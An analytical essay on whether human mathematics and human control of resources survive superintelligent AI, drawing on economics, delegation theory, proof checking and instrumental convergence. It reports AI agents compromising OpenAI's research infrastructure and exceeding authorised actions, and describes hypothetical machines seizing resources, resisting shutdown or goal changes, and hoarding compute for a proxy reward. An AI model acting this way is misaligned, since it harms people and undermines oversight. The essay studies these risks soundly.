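Borretti thinks AI systems will eventually take mathematics so far that nobody could get from the elementary material to the frontier in a lifetime, however narrowly they specialised. Barak replies that people have always coped with complexity by inventing better abstractions, which is how undergraduates can now learn quantum mechanics. He accepts that we may not follow every step of a proof, just as we do not check a computer's multiplication. Neither has decisive evidence yet. But even if Borretti is right about the frontier, people could spend their whole lives on the mathematics still within their reach.

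### When people want their work to matter

Mathematicians might not want to keep doing mathematics. Borretti argues that very few people can keep up an activity for long through enjoyment alone, because we also care about status and being useful. He still writes programs for pleasure, but finds it demoralising to wonder whether anyone would care if he designed a new programming language. A mathematician might feel the same about proving a theorem that has been in the library for years.

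A small economic model shows what this could mean for a very rich society. Each person has one unit of capital. Its owners divide it between machines that work alone and tools that help people to work. A machine that works alone produces *A* units of output for each unit of capital. If a fraction *h* of the capital goes into tools, each person produces √*h* with them. Everyone receives an equal share of the total, so income per person is:

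*y* = *A*(1 − *h*) + √*h*

In the model, how much work matters is measured by how fast output would rise if people worked a little more, which is *m* = ½√*h*. Owners shift capital towards the automatic machines until the last unit earns the same in both uses, which happens at √*h* = 1/(2*A*) for any *A* of at least 0.5. Substituting this into the formulas for *y* and *m* gives *y* = *A* + 1/(4*A*) and *m* = 1/(4*A*). As automation improves, income rises and work matters less.

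The effect on well-being depends on whether income can make up for work that no longer matters. The table uses one simple formula for people who can accept income in place of work that matters, and another for people who need both.

| Productivity of automation (*A*) | Income (*y*) | How much work matters (*m*) | Well-being if income can make up the loss (*y* + *m*) | Well-being if people need both (1/(1/*y* + 1/*m*)) |
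|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.55 | 1.005 | 0.45 | 1.46 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 5.05 | 0.05 | 5.10 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 0.005 | 50.0 | 0.005 |

Both groups lose at first. When *A* rises from 0.5 to 0.55, income grows by less than half a percent while work matters 9% less. After that, people who can accept more income in place of useful work become better off without limit. People who need both end up with almost no well-being, although they are fifty times richer and share everything equally. If they cared much more about income than about useful work, some intermediate level of automation would suit them best. Subsidised wages would not solve the problem, because a subsidy does not make the work more useful.

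We cannot tell from the model which formula is closer to the truth, and output is a crude measure of whether work matters. Someone who explains a known theorem to a friend may find that doing so matters a great deal. Venkatesh was content to do mathematics among people who were much better at it. But some mathematicians might give up the subject once they could no longer discover anything new, even if society offered to pay them for life. A rich world could then have less human mathematics than ours simply because fewer people wanted to do it.

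### Why a rich country might stop paying

Governments can also refuse to pay for mathematics that their citizens want and could easily afford. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the NSF's mathematics division from about $248 million to $56.8 million, according to Pierson. The cut would have saved about $191 million, or 0.0006% of GDP. The low cost of mathematics did not protect it, because a low cost doesn't give anybody a reason to buy something. The request came about a year before OpenAI's result on the unit distance problem, so the success of AI cannot have been the reason for it.

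The administration asked for $3.9 billion for the NSF, but Congress provided $8.75 billion, close to the previous year's budget. Funding for the programme that pays for graduate fellowships across the sciences still fell from $433 million to $285 million, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026). Researchers also have to wait for the NSF to distribute its money. In spring 2026 it was doing so even more slowly than in 2025, when science agencies cancelled thousands of grants, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026).

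The administration has again proposed deep cuts for 2027. Its plan would put NSF spending on mathematics and the physical sciences two-thirds below the 2025 level and reduce the number of graduate students the agency supports from 40,200 to 13,000. Spending on AI would fall by about a third, much less than the agency's budget as a whole, so AI's share of that budget would rise from about 11% to 17%. Officials can also cite the White House report on "legacy" research institutions to support such changes.

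These cuts are strong evidence that wealth alone does not produce funding, but weaker evidence about what a post-scarcity world would do. Governments today have to weigh mathematics against defence, pensions and tax cuts. With a hundred times the output, they might fund it more readily, although they would still have other uses for the money. Defenders of the abundance argument can also reply that premise 3 requires only that someone values mathematics, and that this need not be a government. If public money disappeared, a few rich enthusiasts could replace it, but only while they had fortunes to spend.

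### Whether the people who care still have the money

Growth would greatly reduce the fraction of the world's resources that these enthusiasts need. In an American economy a hundred times larger than today's, the mathematics division's present budget would be about one part in twelve million. Humans could lose nearly everything they own and still fund mathematics at that level, provided they could actually spend what was left and prices stayed the same. But AI systems that needed huge amounts of compute might bid up its price, and human buyers would then need a larger fraction to get the same number of proofs.

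Growth cannot guarantee that humans will keep even one part in twelve million. Total output, however large, therefore cannot establish premise 4, that whoever values mathematics can pay for it.

AI systems might themselves pay for human mathematics. Borretti fears that people will become "at best, like pets under the care of vastly more powerful entities". If the AI systems in charge enjoyed watching people do mathematics, or wanted them to be happy, they might provide libraries, tutors and comfortable incomes. To the mathematicians, this could look much like the happy ending that the abundance argument predicts. But the mathematicians could not insist that the support continue, and it would stop if the AI systems found a better use for the resources.

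Two of the scholars in Barak's history were killed after the regimes they depended on lost power, although the new rulers could have afforded to support them. Rome captured Syracuse three years after Hiero's death, and a Roman soldier killed Archimedes. Lavoisier had paid for his laboratory partly with income from collecting taxes, and in 1794 the French revolutionary government guillotined him along with other tax collectors.

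## What it takes to control how resources are used

Premise 4 of the abundance argument holds that whoever values mathematics commands enough resources to pay for it. To "command" a resource can mean any of four things:

- Title is legally recognised ownership of a resource, whoever in fact decides its use.
- Income is what the resource earns.
- The right to decide is the legal power to choose what happens to the resource.
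- Effective control is the ability to change how a resource is used, and to make the change last, even when those who manage the resource would choose otherwise.

A family that owns and runs a farm has all four, so it rarely needs to distinguish them. Effective control is also hard to observe. When managers agree with an owner, an outsider can't tell which of them is in control, because the resource would go to the same use either way.

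### A pensioner, an heir and a child king

A pensioner might have $300,000 in an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list. She owns her part of the fund and receives its gains, but the fund's managers cast the votes that come with the shares, and the companies' managers run the factories. If she thinks one company spends too much on data centres, she can do almost nothing about it. She can sell her part of the fund, but then somebody else owns it and the data centres keep running.

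She does have effective control of her savings, because she can withdraw the $300,000 and spend it on a mathematician's salary even if the fund's managers object. This control is enough to make premise 4 true, as long as mathematicians and sellers of compute still accept the money. But the control argument is also about what the companies do, and people could all be rich pensioners and still have very little say in that.

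The beneficiary of a trust may not have title to its property. The trustees own the property and decide how to invest it, while the beneficiary receives the income. But a court will make the trustees follow the terms of the trust. In England, a rule from the 1841 case of Saunders v Vautier also lets adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to everything in a trust end it and take the property, even if the trustees object. People without title can therefore have effective control, but only while a court will hear them and the trustees will obey its orders.

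Louis XIV became king of France in 1643, at age four. His mother, Anne of Austria, governed as regent, with Cardinal Mazarin as chief minister. Louis legally came of age in 1651, but Mazarin kept running the government until his own death in 1661. Louis then announced that he would be his own chief minister. He had the right to decide throughout the years between 1651 and 1661, but he seldom defied Mazarin, so nobody can be sure how much effective control he had.

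A regency usually ends because the child monarch grows up, but humans who left every decision to a superintelligence could not expect to become capable of taking over from it. If they wanted effective control, they would need something like the court that a trust's beneficiary can turn to, which can enforce its decisions against trustees who know far more about investing.

### Getting richer while deciding less

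*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any machine seizing it. It argues that economies and governments serve people for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and they need human work to function. If AI does the work, companies and governments no longer depend on people for it. People also find it harder to steer them, because people without wages have less to spend, and a strike has no effect if nobody needs the strikers' work.

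Losing control of resources could disempower humans relatively or absolutely. In relative disempowerment, humans stay rich in absolute terms while their share of influence over resources shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer get even what they need to live, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Suppose that humans direct all of today's output. If output grows a thousandfold while the share that humans direct falls to 1%, they will direct ten times as much as they do now. They could still buy plenty of mathematics, although they would no longer control 99% of the economy. If their share falls to 0.01%, they will direct only a tenth of today's output, and some of them may go hungry. Relative disempowerment therefore becomes absolute if the human share keeps falling faster than output grows. Whether that happens depends on how ownership changes over time.

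Relative disempowerment might look like prosperity to the people living through it. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that grows quickly while almost all of its activity goes into building computers and running calculations that people can't understand, for goals unrelated to human interests. A vast search for proofs that nobody will read would fit this description.

They also compare what might happen to human culture with what has happened to the Indigenous cultures of North America. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Human mathematics could similarly flourish, with better tools and more enthusiasts than ever, while mathematicians have no influence over how the world uses its compute.

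A large share of resources can be less secure than a small one. Someone who owns a small house has more control over where she lives than a guest in a palace, because the palace's owner can ask the guest to leave. Humans with firm control of 1% of a vast economy might be safer than humans who could use 90% of it only while AI systems allowed them to.

### Why owners approve what they do not understand

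In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained how control can pass to an agent while the owner keeps every legal right. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which tends to go to whoever has the information.

In their model, an owner and an agent both look for a project. Some projects are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The owner finds out what each project would bring with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. If the owner knows, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent knows, the agent proposes its favourite and the owner approves it, provided that their interests overlap enough for the proposal to be better than nothing on average. This gives three possible outcomes:

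- The owner's choice goes ahead with probability *E*.
- The agent's choice goes ahead with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.
- Nothing happens with probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*).

If the owner is informed 20% of the time and the agent 90% of the time, the agent's choice goes ahead in 72% of cases. If the agent is always informed and the owner only 1% of the time, it goes ahead in 99% of cases. The owner always has the right to overrule the agent but rarely has a reason to.

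She might also stop trying to learn, because in the model she gains less from studying the projects herself as the agent becomes better informed. Let *B* be the value to her of her favourite project, and suppose the agent's favourite gives her a fraction *α* of this on average. If she learns nothing and the agent is informed with probability *e*, she can expect *αeB*, so learning is worth *B*(1 − *αe*) to her. With *α* at 0.9, this is 0.55*B* when the agent is informed half the time, but only 0.1*B* when the agent is always informed.

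*When AI builds itself* reports an early sign that researchers may be tempted to defer to AI. Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed its models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and the suggestion from an April 2026 model in 64%. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, these figures do not mean that Claude has better judgement overall. But a researcher who expected the AI to be right more often than they were would have a good reason to stop overruling it.

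It can still make sense for an owner who knows very little to overrule her agent. Suppose a proposal has a 90% chance of earning her $10 million and a 10% chance of failing. If failure would lose her $20 million, approving the proposal gains her $7 million on average. If failure would lose her $1 billion, approving it loses her $91 million on average, and she should refuse even though the project would probably go well. She needs to know only how bad the worst case is, but the agent may be the only one who can tell her.

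A person's refusal of a project works only if she can live without the project and somebody carries out her order. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company temporarily shut down a service it needed for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. Nobody had to understand everything the agents had done, because it was obvious that something was wrong and the company could wait. A city that relied on AI systems for its water and electricity could not switch them off so easily. Aghion and Tirole point out that an agent has more real authority when decisions are urgent or the owner has too many to make.

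### A committee with a compute budget

Suppose a committee of people has 100 units of compute and ten research programmes to choose from. Each programme needs 20 units, so only five can run. Four of the ten would lead to something people would value, but only AI systems can understand the programmes. One such system, the ranker, puts them in order. The law gives the committee the final decision.

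If the ranker's order has nothing to do with what people value, its top five will include two valuable programmes on average. The committee can veto one of the five, and the sixth then moves up. Since the committee can't tell which programmes are valuable, it will still get two on average, so its veto changes what the machines do without improving the result. If the ranker ranks valuable programmes highly, a blind veto makes the result worse. For example, if all four valuable programmes were in the top five, striking one of the five at random would leave 3.2 on average.

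The committee therefore has effective control in the sense that it can change how the compute is used and make the change last. But it cannot steer, because it does not know which changes would bring it closer to what it wants.

A veto is more useful if the committee has a good fallback. Suppose the committee also understands an old programme and can give that programme 40 units whenever it rejects the ranker's whole plan, leaving the other 60 idle. To get the other 60 units used, the ranker has to offer a plan the committee likes at least as much as this fallback, such as one that keeps 40 units for the old programme. If the only fallback is to leave every machine idle, the ranker could win approval by offering the old programme a single unit. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of bargaining in 1978, using a case where officials propose a budget and voters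 can only accept or reject it.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that blocking one use of compute may do little to reduce the total. After early evidence that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, the company restricted where staff could run it. In the following week, according to OpenAI, models of Astra's class received 59.2% less of the hardware for one type of training, while other models received 17.2% more, which offset about 85% of the reduction. People could still redirect the company's hardware, but within a week they had put most of the freed hardware to other uses.

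**Setting the total** is a different power, and the committee needs only an energy meter to use it. If it cuts the budget from 100 units to 80, the energy saved can heat homes, however highly the ranker values another proof. This would protect people from a search for proofs that could otherwise use any amount of energy, provided the ranker could not earn money and rent more machines elsewhere. But the ranker still decides what to cut. If it ranked a programme that explains new mathematics to people fifth, the cut would end that programme and leave the top four untouched.

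**Choosing the criterion** lets the committee influence what goes on the list. It might tell the ranker to favour the programmes that produce the most new theorems. The ranker could then fund a programme that adds pairs of enormous numbers and records each sum as a theorem. That programme would meet the criterion, so the committee would have to think of a better one.

Anthropic ran a more serious test in April 2026, when it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety about how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work,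 which cost about $18,000 in compute. Anthropic says the result did not carry over cleanly to its full-scale models, so the agents did extremely well by the criterion people gave them without fully solving the underlying problem.

Even with a perfect criterion, the committee would need to know whether the ranker was following it. It could record predictions and compare them with what happened, which would work well for a programme that promised a cheaper battery within a year but badly for pure mathematics, where a result may find its first use decades later. Barak argues similarly on Windows on Theory that even if communities of AI scholars could match the value of human ones, we would have no way to verify this in the near future.

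**Replacing the ranker** is the most far-reaching of these powers, but the committee has to know when to use it and what to install instead. A second ranker can help if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If each gets 10% of choices wrong, both will be wrong about the same choice only 1% of the time, and the committee can learn a lot from where they disagree. But if both learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, they will always agree and the second adds nothing. The committee also gains little from replacing the ranker if it relies on the old one to choose the successor.

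### Why a proof is easier to check than a budget

Mathematicians seem to have solved a similar problem, since they can rely on a proof from a machine they neither understand nor trust. A proof checker such as Lean compares patterns of symbols. For example, one rule of logic allows the line "Q" if earlier lines read "P" and "if P, then Q". The checker can confirm that those earlier lines are present without interpreting P or Q. If every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by such a rule, the last line is a theorem, regardless of the author's motives.

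People can check a machine's proof without learning anything from it. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh gives an example from a program called OTTER, which showed that a single equation is enough to define a group, the structure mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The usual definitions need several axioms. OTTER's proof is only about thirty lines long, but even the first few steps are very hard to follow. Splitting them into smaller steps makes each one easier but makes the whole proof unmanageably long.

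The checker also can't verify that the theorem is the one people wanted. Klowden and Tao's *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's last theorem, which says that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians take for granted that the numbers start at 1. If an AI system lets them start at 0, it can prove the theorem false, because 0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3, and the proof would pass every formal check.

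For a theorem, people can usually avoid this by reading one statement carefully, but for a budget it is much harder. Suppose the committee has three new programmes that can each use any amount of compute, and the ranker predicts that they will earn 5, 3 and 2 points per unit. Giving all 100 units to the first programme earns 500 points, and moving one unit elsewhere loses at least 2 of them. A computer can check this instantly. But it cannot check that the first programme will earn 5 points per unit, which is a prediction about the world, or that the points measure everything the committee cares about. For example, if the points leave out drinking water, the highest-scoring plan might use the town's reservoir to cool the machines.

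The committee could forbid this and check the water meter. It could add similar rules about electricity, land and noise, and each would give it real control over one thing it cares about. But it would still have to think of every important rule in advance, or discover the missing ones when something went wrong.

Logic can't determine what resources should be used for. Venkatesh quotes the American mathematician Edward Huntington, who observed that axioms may force a particular answer to a question but don't require anyone to ask it. The question comes from "the realm of human volition". Likewise, a proof that a budget is the best possible starts from an aim that somebody had to choose.

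### Whether control requires understanding

People control many things they don't understand. A patient who knows no medicine can refuse an operation, and she can usually choose sensibly because she can ask a second doctor. If the operation goes wrong, she can sue, and the court will hear from expert witnesses. She can tell for herself whether she feels better, but the rest depends on other people who understand medicine.

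In a world run by superintelligence, there might be no people who understand the mathematics. This is a good reason to take seriously Litt's May 2026 argument for paying people to keep understanding it. Someone who never reads a proof could still benefit from living among people who can read them, just as a patient benefits from doctors she never meets.

Tao warned in July that mathematicians were "very, very close" to having a major result that had passed every check but that no human could understand or explain, according to Understanding AI. Four months later, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came close to fitting that description.

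Not understanding the proof matters little to people who only want to know whether the hypothesis is true. They can rely on the result in further work, as they rely on a calculator. It matters much more when people have to decide what to fund next. A committee that knows the hypothesis is true but not why can't judge whether the methods behind the proof deserve another thousand units of compute, so it would have to ask the ranker.

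Understanding can disappear even when people write the proofs. The mathematician William Thurston recalled in 1994 that early in his career he had quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers. He was less successful at explaining the ideas behind them, and other mathematicians left the field. The mathematician Timothy Gowers fears that AI could have the same effect on almost all of mathematics, as in Litt's worst case.

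Barak is more optimistic, because he expects better abstractions to keep AI's discoveries within people's reach. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Kun and Thom's simpler version of the non-sofic group fits his view, but Claude's Hadamard result came without an explanation. An abstraction that helps a reader follow a proof may also not help a committee choose between programmes, especially if the AI that wrote the committee's summary is also seeking the funding.

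A harsher objection, which Borretti raises in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, is that competition puts firms that insist on human understanding at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect companies that keep strict human oversight to become uncompetitive. Suppose AI systems at two firms need a week to find each improvement, and each improvement raises productivity by 2%. The first firm uses every improvement at once, so after a year and 52 improvements it is about 2.8 times as productive as when it started. The second spends four weeks studying each improvement before using it and looking for the next, so it completes only about ten rounds in a year and becomes about 1.2 times as productive.

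The calculation assumes that nobody else sets the rules. If every firm had to wait four weeks, none would lose to a rival by waiting. Borretti himself says that nothing people do is inevitable and that they can choose not to make themselves obsolete. He also cannot be right about every kind of understanding, because people can study a result while a firm is already using it. A government or a rich enthusiast could pay mathematicians to spend ten years on a theorem that engineers had started using on the first day. This would preserve the expertise without slowing the firm. But the mathematicians' understanding would come too late to stop a bad decision about that theorem, so it would help with control only by improving decisions about later ones.

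Understanding alone would not give people control either. In 2026, mathematicians still understood their subject well enough to have strong opinions about its direction, but AI companies decided how to use the compute.

### How much people have delegated so far

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research they hand over to AI. Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI with six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, where AI "leads", it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people on at least 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

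These are Claude's own ratings. Vlădescu (2026) explains in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* that one Claude agent searched internal messages and documents for about 15,000 tasks, another investigated how people and AI had done them, and a third rated AI's contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work, and there is no standard method for comparing the results with those of other companies.

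Anthropic has since published newer figures, though only for code, in the filing for its stock market debut. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) reports from the filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing its work. Writing most of the code does not give Claude control over what the code is for.

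OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. Its other data partly support this. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning makes up a tiny part of the text its agents produce, but this is weak evidence about who decides, since a person can choose in one sentence a programme that an agent may need a million lines to carry out.

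The right to make final decisions may give people less control as the amount of work they have to review grows. Anthropic estimated in October that reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week in some teams, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the company's study. If that reading takes 20 hours a week now, ten times as much output would take 200 hours a week, or five times a 40-hour working week. One employee told Anthropic about days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

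Anthropic therefore uses AI to decide what people should look at. One of its monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people receive about 50 of the most serious cases. Business Today puts the flagged transcripts at one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People see one transcript in every one or two million by this route, although they also see some of the agents' work while doing their ordinary jobs. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Anthropic's staff have the right to stop any agent, but they depend on other AI systems to identify when they should.

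Outsiders know even less. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 with access to internal data and staff. It found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon become more important. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published report, and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR warned that readers would have to trust its judgement more than usual.

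## What it means for optimisation to be non-human

People who leave a decision to a machine can still get what they want, as long as the machine optimises for it. According to Premise 2 of the control argument, this would not last once AI runs production.

Optimisation pressure is a process that steers the world towards outcomes that rank high on some criterion. It is non-human if the criterion doesn't depend on what people want. A single powerful agent with a strange goal could create non-human pressure. Competition among ordinary firms or AI systems could also create it, even if none of them is hostile, if only the fastest-growing ones survive.

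### Measuring optimisation in bits

The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), proposed a way to put a number on how strongly something steers. It requires a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them:

1. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that happened.
2. Divide by the total number of possible outcomes.
3. Take the negative base-2 logarithm of the result.

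The answer is in bits, and each extra bit means hitting a target half as large. A one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits.

Suppose a town has ten units of energy to divide, in whole units, among homes, farms and a search for proofs. It can do this in 66 ways. If we rank them by how much energy the search gets, the top division gives it all ten units. Only one division in 66 ranks that high, so reaching it takes log₂ 66, or about 6, bits of optimisation. Giving the search eight units takes about 3.5 bits, because six of the 66 divisions rank at least that high.

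The townspeople need both warmth and food, so they might rank the same 66 divisions by whichever of homes and farms gets less. Their best outcome is five units for each, which also takes about 6 bits. Giving everything to the search scores 0 bits by their ranking, because no division is worse. A machine that gives everything to the search is a strong optimiser by one ranking but not by the other. Whether the pressure is human depends on the ranking, and we can't infer that from the number of bits.

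The number also depends on what would have happened anyway. The example treats all 66 divisions as equally likely, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, allows any default probabilities. If the local energy market would give everything to the search half the time anyway, reaching that outcome takes only 1 bit of optimisation.

Someone who invents the ranking after seeing the outcome can make any outcome look highly optimised. A particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so it would score 30 bits for a mind that wanted that sequence. Yudkowsky's answer is to talk about optimisation only when it helps us predict what will happen. It helps most when we can predict the result better than the steps. Most people can't predict a chess program's moves, but they can predict that it will beat them. Nobody knows which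 firm will find a cheaper way to make a computer chip, but we can fairly safely predict that one of them will. A market can therefore count as an optimiser without having a mind.

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems. A reader objected under his post that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely outcomes, so the measure does not isolate intelligence. This hardly matters for the townspeople, because their homes are equally cold whether the machine that took the energy was clever or rich.

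### The machine that takes the planet for a proof

Bostrom's story of a machine that uses up the solar system to prove the Riemann hypothesis resembles an older example from Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at MIT. Minsky's machine takes over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers for the same proof. It takes the power stations because its computers run on electricity, and it need not dislike anybody to do so.

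Minsky's machine illustrates instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro listed several of these in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), including staying in operation, protecting one's goals from change, improving oneself and acquiring resources. He called them "drives", meaning tendencies that an AI system will have unless something specifically counteracts them. Bostrom gave a similar list in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine clever enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis would not necessarily care about people.

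More hardware would make Minsky's machine more likely to find a proof. If people switched it off or gave it a different goal, it would probably never find one. People also use energy that could run more computers. The machine therefore has a reason to take resources from people and to stop them from interfering, although people are not part of its goal.

Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 without disrupting the rest of the world. That doesn't refute Minsky's argument, because his machine has only one goal and no instruction to stop. Suppose it finds a proof and calculates a 99.9% probability that the proof is correct. A person would have better uses for the world's electricity, but the machine would use it to raise that probability to 99.99%.

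### What happens to things the goal leaves out

The obvious solution is to give the machine a goal that includes what people need. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when the goal leaves something out. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world that all compete for limited resources. The person gives a machine a score to maximise, but the score covers only some of those features.

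If the machine settles on a final state, every feature missing from the score must be at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something that counts towards the score. That would improve the score, so the machine could not have finished.

Their own example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring the squares of the four levels to add up to no more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers put only those two in the score. The table follows one possible path, with starting levels chosen for illustration.

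| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's score | Total value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The machine's score keeps rising, but the total value rises and then falls. Designers who checked the total value early on would have good reason to think the machine was helping.

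In this example, people end up only slightly worse off than when they started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find conditions under which the machine eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough, as the food supply would if it fell to zero.

The result does not require a malicious machine or any particular method of optimising, but it does need several other assumptions:

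- The features compete for the same resources, so that raising one indefinitely means lowering another.
- More of anything in the score always raises it, so the machine never has enough.
- The machine keeps going until it has got as much as it can.
- Nobody changes the score.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for people.

If a machine were told to spend at most 100 units of energy on one theorem and then stop, and it did so, the second and third assumptions would not hold. This is why limited tasks are much safer than open-ended ones.

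Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other solutions. One is for the machine to keep everything outside its score exactly as it was, so that any gain in the score would be a real gain. But it would need a list of what to leave alone, and that list may be enormous.

People could also keep updating the score. At the start of the example, extra revenue and engagement are worth more to the designers than the diversity and well-being they give up. Once all four levels reach 5, this is no longer true, so the designers should stop the machine or give it a new score. This method works if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change the score. The last condition requires people to have effective control. A badly written goal is therefore much more dangerous once they have lost it.

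Designers can also go wrong by rewarding something useful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows this with an agent that gets a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal. Suppose a machine earns 100 points for each proof but can finish only one every 100 days, an average of 1 point a day. Its trainers notice that machines with more computers prove more theorems, so they also give it 5 points for each day it holds a large stock of computers. The machine can now average 5 points a day by guarding its computers and never using them for a proof. The daily reward is only a twentieth of the reward for a proof, but it is enough to stop the machine from doing mathematics. Computing hardware could then take resources away from people without producing any theorems.

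### Whether most goals lead to taking resources

More hardware helps Minsky's machine achieve its goal. Instrumental convergence is a much broader claim, because it is supposed to apply to a wide range of goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the claim with decision theory and finds much less support for it than Bostrom does.

He first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, a machine might benefit from controlling every power station but still be worse off if it tried to seize them.

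Gallow then imagines a superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. For any two options, it is as likely to prefer the first as the second. For example, it is as likely to have a strong desire to seize the power stations as a strong desire not to. But he finds that such an agent is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are or give it more choices later.

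Suppose an agent can take a prize today or wait and choose one of nine others, and we have no reason to think it prefers any one of the ten. It will take today's prize only if it wants that one most, so there is a 90% chance that it will wait. Gallow shows that this bias towards keeping options open can also favour playing Russian roulette, if the safe option ends the game and each round the agent survives gives it another choice. The bias is therefore different from a drive to survive, and Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. He concludes that his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of a catastrophe.

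Gallow's result depends heavily on the assumption that a machine's desires are random. He adopts it because Bostrom's argument seems to need it, but he thinks it reasonable to doubt that training would produce desires at random. Companies train AI systems to prove theorems, write programs and make money, and extra compute usually helps with all of these. The result is therefore a good reply to the claim that almost any goal would lead a machine to take over the world's resources, but it gives little reassurance about a machine that wants as many theorems as possible. Gallow also gives the example of a machine that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and so has reason not to stop and gather resources.

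*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also finds some truth in instrumental convergence but casts doubt on how much it predicts. We often cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. A fleet of ships might give more power to an agent that wants to trade, and a data centre to one that wants proofs. But the paper finds the idea more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could have everything would not need to choose between the ships and the data centre. A superintelligence that ran most of the economy would be closer to that position than any system today, so this doubt would apply less to it.

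Other philosophers question individual steps in the argument. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and finds two existing accounts inadequate. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals. If they are right, a superintelligence might let people correct a badly written goal, although its rationality would not guarantee this.

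Gallow thinks we need careful empirical work on what AI systems are likely to want. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents at leading companies went beyond what their operators had authorised, so people cannot assume that an agent will use only the methods they had in mind.

### How competition can optimise without an optimiser

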